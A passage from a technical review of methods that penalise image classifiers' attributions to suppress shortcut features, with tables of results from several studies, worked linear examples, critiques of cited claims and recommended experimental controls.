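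The order of the methods was reversed for plausibility. Invariance and alignment raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 points on average, while sufficiency raised it less. The increase was clearest for gradient-based attributions, which the penalties had used in training. It was weaker for LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which measure how the output changes when parts of the image are removed. Ferreira and colleagues found a similar gap for text between the attribution method used in training and other methods.

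**Faithfulness.** The team removed pixels step by step, once from the most to the least important and once in the opposite order. They combined the results into the score

DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

where n is the number of steps. Mᵢ is 1 if the network still makes its original prediction after i steps of removing the most important pixels first, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is the same for removing the least important first. The score is high if the prediction changes early in one order and late in the other, and the cubed factor gives the early steps more weight.

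The faithfulness scores followed neither accuracy nor plausibility. With the strongest background shortcut, sufficiency improved accuracy and reliance on the garment, but faithfulness fell for all six attribution methods tested. The test may explain part of this drop. It replaces pixels with the average colour, and a network trained on average-colour backgrounds may keep its prediction for longer as a result, whatever the quality of the heatmap. A second version of the test, which adds noise to the pixels, led to similar overall conclusions, so the replacement colour is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

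With the strongest patch shortcut, combining all four objectives improved accuracy under shift, increased the network's reliance on the garment and moved the heatmaps onto it, but faithfulness fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations had moved further towards the garment than the network's behaviour had. An ordinary network could score higher on faithfulness because its heatmap correctly identified the patch it was using, so a high score does not indicate that a network uses the right evidence.

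They interpret the results through Goodhart's law, which also fits the attention losses in text. Once training rewards heatmaps that match the garment, a match becomes weaker evidence that the network uses the garment. As a direct test, they propose training networks towards deliberately implausible heatmaps and seeing how far the heatmaps can change without the networks' behaviour changing.

Their experiments penalise gradients only at the training images. The experiments also leave out R4 and training on the worst alteration of the background, so the small gains from attribution penalties are weak evidence about methods that cover a neighbourhood of each image. Sufficiency is closer to those methods, because it requires a correct output after a large change to the background.

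### What a mask cannot express

A mask marks positions, but a colour cast covers the whole image. A mask that marks everything outside the garment as irrelevant leaves the tint on the garment, while one that marks the whole image treats the garment itself as irrelevant. Dembinsky and colleagues accordingly found that sufficiency was weaker and less consistent on colour casts than on patches. A developer who knew about the cast could instead vary the tint of every training image, which requires no mask.

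An outline of the lesion excludes everything around it, including shortcuts that nobody has noticed, while a mask over the patch excludes only the patch. Neither excludes an unnoticed shortcut within the lesion, such as the scale of the image. Heatmaps may not reveal such a shortcut, since a heatmap that highlights the lesion looks the same whether the network uses the lesion's shape or its scale.

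Ghitu and colleagues warned that suppressing one shortcut can give another more weight, and a linear model shows how. Suppose the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the model predicts it from three features. Each feature equals y plus independent noise, with variance 1 for the core feature, 0.25 for a patch and 0.5 for a colour cast. Each feature's least-squares weight is proportional to the inverse of its noise variance.

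| Feature | Weight with the patch | Weight without the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Patch | 0.5 | 0 |
| Colour cast | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Suppose the cast reverses at test time while the patch still matches the label. For y = +1, the model that uses the patch has an average output of 0.125 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.375, which has the correct sign. The model that ignores the patch has an average output of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so it is usually wrong. Removing the patch doubled the weights of both the core feature and the cast. A test that changes only the patch would show an improvement but not the new weakness.

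### Learned masks

The tests with damaged masks in R4 suggest that inaccurate masks cause harm, and one remedy is to learn better ones. *From Attribution to Action* introduced ALIGN, which trains a second network, the masker, alongside the classifier. The masker learns to select a small, smooth region that keeps the classifier confident in the correct class when everything else is blacked out, and leaves it unconfident when the region itself is removed. The classifier then learns to match its Grad-CAM heatmap to this region. Training alternates between the two networks, and the classifier's training also uses the blended images and heatmaps of DRE.

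The theoretical case for ALIGN compares a model that uses every feature with one that uses only the object. If labels and outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the distribution of labels does not change, one lemma states that

|MSE_T − MSE_S| ≤ 4 · |E_T[f(x)] − E_S[f(x)]|

where S is the training distribution, T the shifted one, MSE the mean squared error and E the average. This is meant to link good masks to small errors under shift, because a model that ignores the background should change its output less. As printed, the bound fails for a reversed shortcut. If a model outputs y in training and −y afterwards, its mean squared error rises from 0 to 4. With equally common labels, its average output is 0 both times, so the bound says that the error cannot change.

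A correct version compares each image with its counterpart after the shift and averages the size of the change in output. The change in error is at most four times that average. But the gradient at the training images does not limit that average, as the cubic from the earlier example shows. The lemma that relates gradients to output changes applies only if the background gradient is small everywhere between the two images.

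ALIGN's results on out-of-distribution images are mixed. The team trained it on one VLCS photograph collection at a time and tested it on the other three. It had the highest accuracy of five methods in eight of the twelve transfers but was less accurate than ordinary training in the other four. Its average accuracy was 65.9%, against 64.6% for ordinary training. Compared with ordinary training, ALIGN gained the most when trained on LabelMe, about six points on average, and lost about three points when trained on SUN09. The table does not include variation between runs. Since the VLCS collections differ in more than their backgrounds, the results do not show how much of the gain comes from using the background less.

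Mask quality did matter in tests on familiar data. Replacing ALIGN's learned masks with those of the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, lowered accuracy on all eight datasets. On six of them, accuracy was also lower than with training without masks.

But the masker has no independent information about which regions are relevant. Its objective rewards whatever region supports the classifier's confidence in the correct label. On the skin images, if the classifier recognises benign lesions by their patches, the masker would learn to mark the patches. Training the classifier to match that mask would reinforce the shortcut.

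### Labels for the shortcut in place of masks

*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) replaces the mask with a label for the shortcut. For a photograph of a dog on a beach, the training data include labels for the breed and the background but not the dog's location. One network learns to predict the breed and another the background. The loss penalizes overlap between their Grad-CAM heatmaps, so the breed network is trained to use different parts of the image from the background network.

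The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent over three runs. Each group contains the images that share a label and a shortcut value. GroupDRO uses the same shortcut labels but no heatmaps, and concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. The eX2L results use the mean absolute difference between the heatmaps, the measure that did best on the hardest test.

| Data set | Shortcut | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | eX2L |
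|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Colour of the digit | 25.1 ± 2.5 | 63.8 ± 3.5 | 67.6 ± 1.4 |
| Waterbirds | Land or water background | 23.7 ± 21.1 | 86.0 ± 1.2 | 87.5 ± 0.6 |
| CelebA | Gender, when predicting hair colour | 39.6 ± 2.6 | 84.1 ± 0.6 | 82.6 ± 2.0 |
| Spawrious, easy | Background of a dog | 84.1 ± 2.0 | 90.3 ± 1.0 | 88.1 ± 1.1 |
| Spawrious, hard | Background of a dog | 54.9 ± 2.5 | 54.4 ± 1.4 | 66.3 ± 8.7 |

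GroupDRO is a fairer baseline than ordinary training because, like eX2L, it draws training examples equally from all groups. eX2L depends heavily on this balanced sampling. In a preliminary test on Waterbirds using cosine similarity between the heatmaps, worst-group accuracy was 18.1% with ordinary sampling and 85.7% with balanced sampling. Medina and colleagues do not report results for balanced sampling without the heatmap penalty, which would show how much the penalty adds.

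eX2L does slightly better than GroupDRO on two data sets and slightly worse on two others. Its main success is on the hard version of Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures in which each breed appears with two backgrounds in training and different ones in testing. The gain of 11.9 points is about 2.3 standard errors, and it comes from the best of five versions of eX2L. The other four scored between 38.0% and 64.3%. With a larger network, ConvNeXt-Base, the gain over GroupDRO was 2.8 points.

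The method also works less well when the shortcut shares pixels with the core feature. On CelebA, hair colour and gender both involve the hair, so separating the heatmaps can suppress legitimate evidence. Medina and colleagues found that penalties more tolerant of overlap worked better on this dataset, and the best of them performed as well as GroupDRO. A colour cast would be even harder to handle, because its heatmap could cover the entire image.

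### Penalising regions that can decide a prediction

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, replace the gradient with an attribution based on larger changes to the input. They divide an image into 50 regions and search for a small set that supports the prediction. A set S of regions scores

F(S) = p(y | S only) + 1 − p(y | everything except S)

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class and the missing regions are black. The search adds regions one at a time, choosing those that raise the score most. If the top region lies outside the mask, the loss penalises its score. Regions chosen later incur a penalty if they lie outside the mask and raise the score further.

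Such a penalty can detect a shortcut that a gradient penalty misses. For the cubic f = x₁ + (3x₂ − x₂³)/2, the gradient on the shortcut is zero at the training point (0.5, 1). If f is the log-odds and 0 stands for a missing feature, the shortcut alone gives f = 1 and p = 0.73, while the core feature alone gives f = 0.5 and p = 0.62. The shortcut therefore scores 0.73 + 1 − 0.62 = 1.11 and the core feature 0.89, so the search ranks the shortcut first and the loss penalises it. The result still depends on using black as the replacement, as it does for integrated gradients.

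Chen and colleagues apply the penalty at every tenth training step and only to images that the network already classifies correctly and confidently. On Saliency-Bench, a set of photographs with object masks, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 65.4% for CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, and from 53.8% to 58.1% for a vision transformer. A ResNet-101 improved from 41.2% to 55.9%, but the masked gradient penalty raised its accuracy almost as much, to 55.7%.

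They also compared the attribution penalty with two methods that use the same masks only to remove or replace backgrounds. Across three networks and two data sets, average accuracy was 68.6% with the attribution penalty, 67.6% with backgrounds removed at random and 67.4% with backgrounds swapped between images. The attribution penalty had the highest accuracy in three of the six combinations of network and data set. These results fit the finding of Dembinsky and colleagues that changing the background directly is a strong alternative.

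These tests use photographs from the same source as the training data. The only change in conditions was a single run with random noise added to the images, which does not change the link between a shortcut and a label. With noise, the penalised ResNet-101 was far more accurate than the ordinary one, at 45.7% against 12.2%. The penalised CLIP network was also more accurate, at 61.6% against 60.0%, but it had lost 3.9 points to the noise while the ordinary network had lost 0.8.

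In a preliminary single run, Chen and colleagues also applied the method to a multimodal language model that operates a phone by clicking on its screen. The share of successful clicks rose from 84.6% to 89.2%, compared with 87.7% for reinforcement learning that rewarded correct clicks and used no attributions. Reinforcement learning improved the clicks but lowered the overlap between attributions and the correct button. Chen and colleagues state that overlap with a mask and agreement between attribution methods "do not establish causal grounding, distribution-shift robustness, or deployment safety".

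## Whether the gains come from the explanations or from general smoothing

An attribution penalty can raise accuracy on shifted data even if its masks carry no useful information. A linear model f = w·x shows why, because its input gradient is simply the weight vector w. Suppose each training example's mask marks every feature as irrelevant with probability q, at random. The masked gradient penalty then averages

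λq Σᵢ wᵢ²

which is weight decay of strength λq. In a neural network, the average is λq times the squared length of the whole input gradient, so random masks smooth the function in every direction. An extra loss term also competes with the task loss and can stop the network from fitting the training data too closely. Either effect might weaken a shortcut.

If the gains come from general smoothing, wrong masks should work about as well as right ones, and so should extra weight decay without any masks.

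### Random cues in visual question answering

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tried wrong annotations on VQA-CPv2, a set of questions about pictures. The common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data. For example, "no" is more common than "yes" in training but less common in the test. A model that guesses from the wording of the question therefore does well in training and badly in the test.

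The two methods studied, HINT and SCR, fine-tune an existing network to rely on the right parts of the image. Both measure how sensitive an answer is to an image region by adding up the gradient of the answer's probability over the region's features. HINT penalises the network when this sensitivity ranks the regions differently from human attention maps. SCR penalises it when the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. SCR's second phase adds a penalty when the region that matters most for the correct answer matters even more for a wrong one.

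Shrestha and colleagues then replaced the human cues with irrelevant or random ones. The irrelevant cues reversed the human scores, so the least important regions became the most important. The random cues were either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Without either method, the network scored 84.0% on the training data and 40.1% on the test data.

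| Cues | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

Test accuracy rose by eight to nine points whichever cues the networks were trained on. Networks trained with human cues and those trained on wrong cues were also either both right or both wrong on about 90% of test questions.

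Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by reducing the network's reliance on answers that are common in training. Most of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with HINT and human cues, and to 67.1% with redrawn random cues. On questions about numbers, which often require finding and counting objects, accuracy rose only from 12.0% to about 14%. On VQAv2, where the same answers are common in training and testing, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

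They also dropped the cues and added a loss that pushes the score of every answer, including the correct one, towards zero. When they applied this loss to a fixed 1% of the training questions, the network scored 48.9% on the test data. The loss contains no information about the picture. With a weight of 1, it lowers the ideal score of a correct answer from 1 to ½ and leaves a wrong answer's at 0, so a perfectly fitted network would still rank the answers as before. The gain must therefore depend on how fine-tuning proceeds and where it stops.

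The experiment shows that these two methods did not need correct cues, but it is weaker evidence about whether relying on the right regions would help, because HINT barely achieved that reliance. The rank correlation between its sensitivities and the human scores rose only from 0.01 to 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement, and for 70% of its correct answers the most influential region was not among the three most relevant. The shortcut also lay in the question, so no image annotation could have marked it the way a mask marks a shortcut such as a coloured patch.

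The results by question type also give a small sign that human cues helped. On questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number, SCR scored 48.0% with human cues and 45.1% with random ones. Random cues did better on yes/no questions, which cancelled the difference in the overall score.

Wrong annotations have not always worked as well as right ones. In the VISFIS experiments described earlier, training on random marks gave lower accuracy under shift than ordinary training, while training on the real marks gave higher accuracy. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) reports a similar control for language models that write out a reason along with their answer. Four models were less robust when trained on reasons shuffled between examples than when trained on the real ones. These models learn to write explanations and have no attribution penalty,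 but the result shows that the content of an explanation can matter.

### Masks against weight decay

Ghitu and colleagues found that the number of masks made little difference to methods trained with a fixed weight decay. This led them to examine whether the gains came from the explanations or from general smoothing, by varying the share of masks and the strength of weight decay together on Decoy-MNIST and Decoy DERM.

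On Decoy-MNIST, the accuracy of the older methods dropped quickly when weight decay moved away from its best value, but did not vary with the share of masks. Adv-R4 behaved similarly, though weight decay affected it less. But weight decay made little difference to Cert-R4, the most accurate method on this data set, and its accuracy collapsed only when there were no masks.

Ghitu and colleagues suggest that weight decay is either the main control on robustness in these older methods or at least indispensable to them. If it is indispensable, that would fit the theory that a penalty at the training points affects other inputs only when the function is smooth. But then accuracy should depend on the masks as well as on weight decay, and should drop at least when all the masks are removed. Without any masks, the gradient penalty is zero for every example, and R3 becomes ordinary training with weight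 decay. If R3's accuracy really stays the same as the number of masks falls to zero, the masks contributed nothing.

It is also unclear how much of R3's large improvement over ordinary training on Decoy-MNIST comes from the masks and how much from weight decay, because the ordinary network had no regularisation.

Weight decay may be so effective here because the decoy's shades are only about 0.1 apart, though nobody has tested this explanation. To give the right digit 95% probability over its neighbour, a model must move the log-odds from about −3 to 3 across that distance, a slope of 60. Such a steep slope needs large weights, which weight decay penalises. Decoy DERM has only two classes, so its two colours can be far apart and a much gentler slope could separate them.

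The results on Decoy DERM are harder to interpret. Most methods lost a little accuracy as masks became scarcer, which Ghitu and colleagues attribute to more complex images and larger patches. They also conclude that weight decay plays a huge role for R3, alone or combined with IBP-Ex, but their evidence is that accuracy varied little in either direction. Little variation with weight decay would suggest that its exact strength hardly mattered within the range they tried. Cert-R4's accuracy varied more.

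### When smoothing removes the shortcut and when it removes core features

Weight decay acts on core features as well as shortcuts. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) analysed when this matters by penalising the weights of a linear model, which are also its input gradients.

In their simplest case, the outcome depends on two core features, C and U. The developer knows about C but cannot tell U apart from the shortcut S, which in the training data is a mixture of the two:

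Y = β_C C + β_U U and S = δ_C C + δ_U U

A model can give the shortcut a weight of s and still make exactly the same training predictions as one that ignores it, by lowering its core weights to β_C − sδ_C and β_U − sδ_U. These models therefore have the same task loss, so the penalty determines which one training favors.

Let β_C and β_U both be 1, and let a weak penalty cover all three weights. An L1 penalty, on the sum of absolute weights, removes the shortcut if δ_C + δ_U is at most 1, for positive δ_C and δ_U. Above that, the shortcut can do the work of both core features at a lower total weight. An L2 penalty, on the sum of squared weights, gives

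s = (δ_C + δ_U) / (1 + δ_C² + δ_U²)

This is zero only if δ_C + δ_U = 0. When that sum is zero and C and U are uncorrelated and equally variable, S is uncorrelated with the outcome and useless as a shortcut. So ordinary weight decay never fully removes a useful shortcut in this example.

| Shortcut in training | Penalty | Weight on each core feature | Weight on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4C + 0.4U | L1 | 1 | 0 |
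| 0.4C + 0.4U | L2 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| C + U | L1 | 0 | 1 |
| C + U | L2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Either | L2 on the shortcut only | 1 | 0 |

The last row corresponds to a correct mask, which removes the shortcut without harming the core features. General smoothing cannot do that here. A mask that wrongly covers a core feature puts that feature in the position of U.

Hong and colleagues recommend standardising all features because, they say, this makes δ_C + δ_U equal to 1. For uncorrelated core features, it instead makes δ_C² + δ_U² equal to 1, so δ_C + δ_U exceeds 1 whenever both are positive, and L1 fails. They also state that L2 never increases the weight on a shortcut, but it can. Suppose the outcome equals U, which has variance 1, and the shortcut S is U plus noise of variance 0.01. Least squares gives S a weight of 0, while an L2 penalty of strength 0.1 gives S a weight of 0.45 and U a weight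 of 0.50.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments with synthetic data, every method removed the shortcut when it was correlated only with core features that the developer knew about. When the shortcut was also correlated with unidentified core features, L1 moved all of those features' weight to the shortcut, and L2 spread the weight between those features and the shortcut. Only causal effect regularisation, which penalises each feature more heavily the smaller its estimated effect on the outcome, succeeded. But Hong and colleagues had set this effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which amounts to supplying a correct mask.

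Results on real data depended on the strength of the penalty. The researchers chose sentence pairs so that negation words predicted contradiction in the training set but not in the test set. Penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced the weight on negation words but also made predictions worse. On coloured digits, a suitable strength removed the shortcut. In a multi-layer network, the penalties failed even on the easy synthetic case where they had worked in a linear model. Conclusions from linear models may therefore be too optimistic about both smoothing and masks.

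### Whether penalising wrong reasons leads to right ones

Even with a correct mask, a network that stops using the marked features may not start using the intended ones. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that earlier methods only penalise a network for using the wrong features, which gives them a limited advantage over training on labels alone. A function that always gives the same output also has zero penalty, so the network must learn about the core features from the labels. They add that attributions don't reliably show what a network uses, and that the gradients of the task loss and the explanation loss can point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

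Their alternative, which uses no attributions, masks everything in the image except a small region that is sufficient for the label, such as a bird's beak. Training alternates between fitting the labels and adjusting an added linear layer so that the model's internal features for the full image come to resemble those for the masked one.

They tested it on small training sets, where the network had to tell apart drawings of upward and downward triangles, drawings of foxes and cats, or photographs of two similar bird species. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over 30 networks, on balanced data without a planted shortcut.

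| Data set | Training images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Tao and Shokri's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox or cat | 50 | 59.4 | 61.0 | 75.0 |
| Fox or cat | 1,000 | 83.7 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
| Triangles | 50 | 72.6 | 64.9 | 83.9 |
| Triangles | 100 | 68.7 | 64.3 | 87.4 |
| Birds | 30 | 62.7 | 67.3 | 77.7 |
| Birds | 60 | 68.4 | 74.9 | 86.0 |

The gradient penalty did worse than labels alone in five of the nine combinations of data set and size, and better in four. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between networks. When Tao and Shokri added a coloured or grey square that revealed the class to the training images and removed it for the test, the penalty did worse than labels alone in five of eight cases, but on the birds it was again better, at 73.3% against 69.8%.

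These results support the claim that the penalty often fails to help, but they don't show why. The masks were unusually strict, since everything outside a small distinctive region counted as irrelevant, including much of the fox's head. The learning rates also differed. On the drawings, networks trained with labels only or with the gradient penalty used a rate of 0.01, while Tao and Shokri chose the rates for their own method from nine combinations, using 0.001 for balanced data without planted squares. They also did not test their method with wrong masks, so its advantage could come partly from the lower learning rate or the added layer.

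### Comparison with methods that use group labels

Another way to judge attribution penalties is to compare them with methods that learn which examples contain the shortcut but ignore where it is. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five methods for correcting a network that has already learned a shortcut.

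Two of them use group labels without explanations: GroupDRO, described earlier, and deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use the group labels to find a direction v in a hidden layer along which images with the shortcut differ from images of the same class without it. P-ClArC removes this direction from the hidden representation. RR-ClArC penalises

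(∇ₐf(a) · v)²

where a is the hidden representation of a training image. This is a close relative of the masked gradient penalty, with a direction in place of a mask. The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. It alters images until the network changes its prediction, asks an expert whether the true class has changed, and adds the images whose class has not changed to the training data.

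The tests covered nine versions of five image data sets. Eight of the versions had only 800 training and 200 validation images, and each minority group had eight training and two validation images. The results below are percentages averaged over all nine versions.

| Method | Mean accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| GroupDRO | 71.3 | 48.4 |
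| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 |

With equal access to group labels, penalising sensitivity to the shortcut worked better on average than reweighting the examples. That counts against the idea that attribution penalties are useless, but the comparison put DFR and GroupDRO at a disadvantage. DFR normally uses held-out data, but here it had to reuse 32 training images. The network already classified most of them perfectly, so there was little loss left to reduce. Delzer and Bender also applied GroupDRO after ordinary training instead of from the start. On the one data set with at least 93 training images in every group, DFR reached a mean group accuracy of 82.7%, above RR-ClArC's 79.8%. CFKD had an advantage because its expert was a second network trained on balanced data.

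RR-ClArC was also sensitive to the quality of its group labels. When Delzer and Bender replaced the true labels with labels inferred from clusters of heatmaps, its accuracy on the same data set fell to 68.8%, below the 72.5% of the uncorrected network. For four of the nine versions, the clusters were too poor to use. Delzer and Bender did not test the masked gradient penalty, nor did they test RR-ClArC with a random direction, which would have shown how much of its gain came from smoothing.

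### Controls for a convincing experiment

To test whether the masks matter, experimenters should compare correct masks with wrong masks that cover the same area. The simplest way to make wrong masks is to shuffle the correct ones between images. In Decoy-MNIST, however, the square sits in one of four corners, so a shuffled mask would still cover it a quarter of the time, and experimenters would have to move those masks off the square. In the skin images, only benign images have masks, so the penalty treats the two classes differently wherever the masks lie. The wrong masks should therefore go on the same images as the correct ones. Experimenters should also try the same number of values of the penalty weight λ with each set of masks, since a weight that suits one may not suit the other.

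The network trained without masks needs its own search over weight decay, which the ordinary baseline on Decoy-MNIST lacked. A closer match to the network trained with masks is one trained with a penalty on the gradients of all features, adjusted until the gradients on the core features are equally large in both networks. Any remaining difference in accuracy under distribution shift is then hard to attribute to smoothing.

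Shrestha and colleagues recommend also reporting training accuracy, because a network that uses the right evidence should not need a drastic drop in training accuracy to do well in the test. A drop can be a sign of heavy regularisation, but it can also occur when a network gives up a shortcut that helped on the training data. The other controls are needed to distinguish between these two explanations.

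Experimenters should also choose λ, weight decay and the stopping point without looking at the shifted test set. If the ordinary validation data also contain the shortcut, experimenters need either a fixed rule, such as Ross and colleagues' advice to balance the two losses, or validation data from another source. The validation data must contain enough examples that contradict the shortcut. In most of Delzer and Bender's tests, a group had only two images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They found that the model with the best validation score was sometimes far from the best on the test data.

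Finally, the experiment should check whether the network's use of the shortcut has changed. Ferreira and colleagues recommend measuring this with attribution methods that were not used in training. On images, experimenters can also replace the patch and measure how much the output changes, as long as the replacement differs from any used in training.
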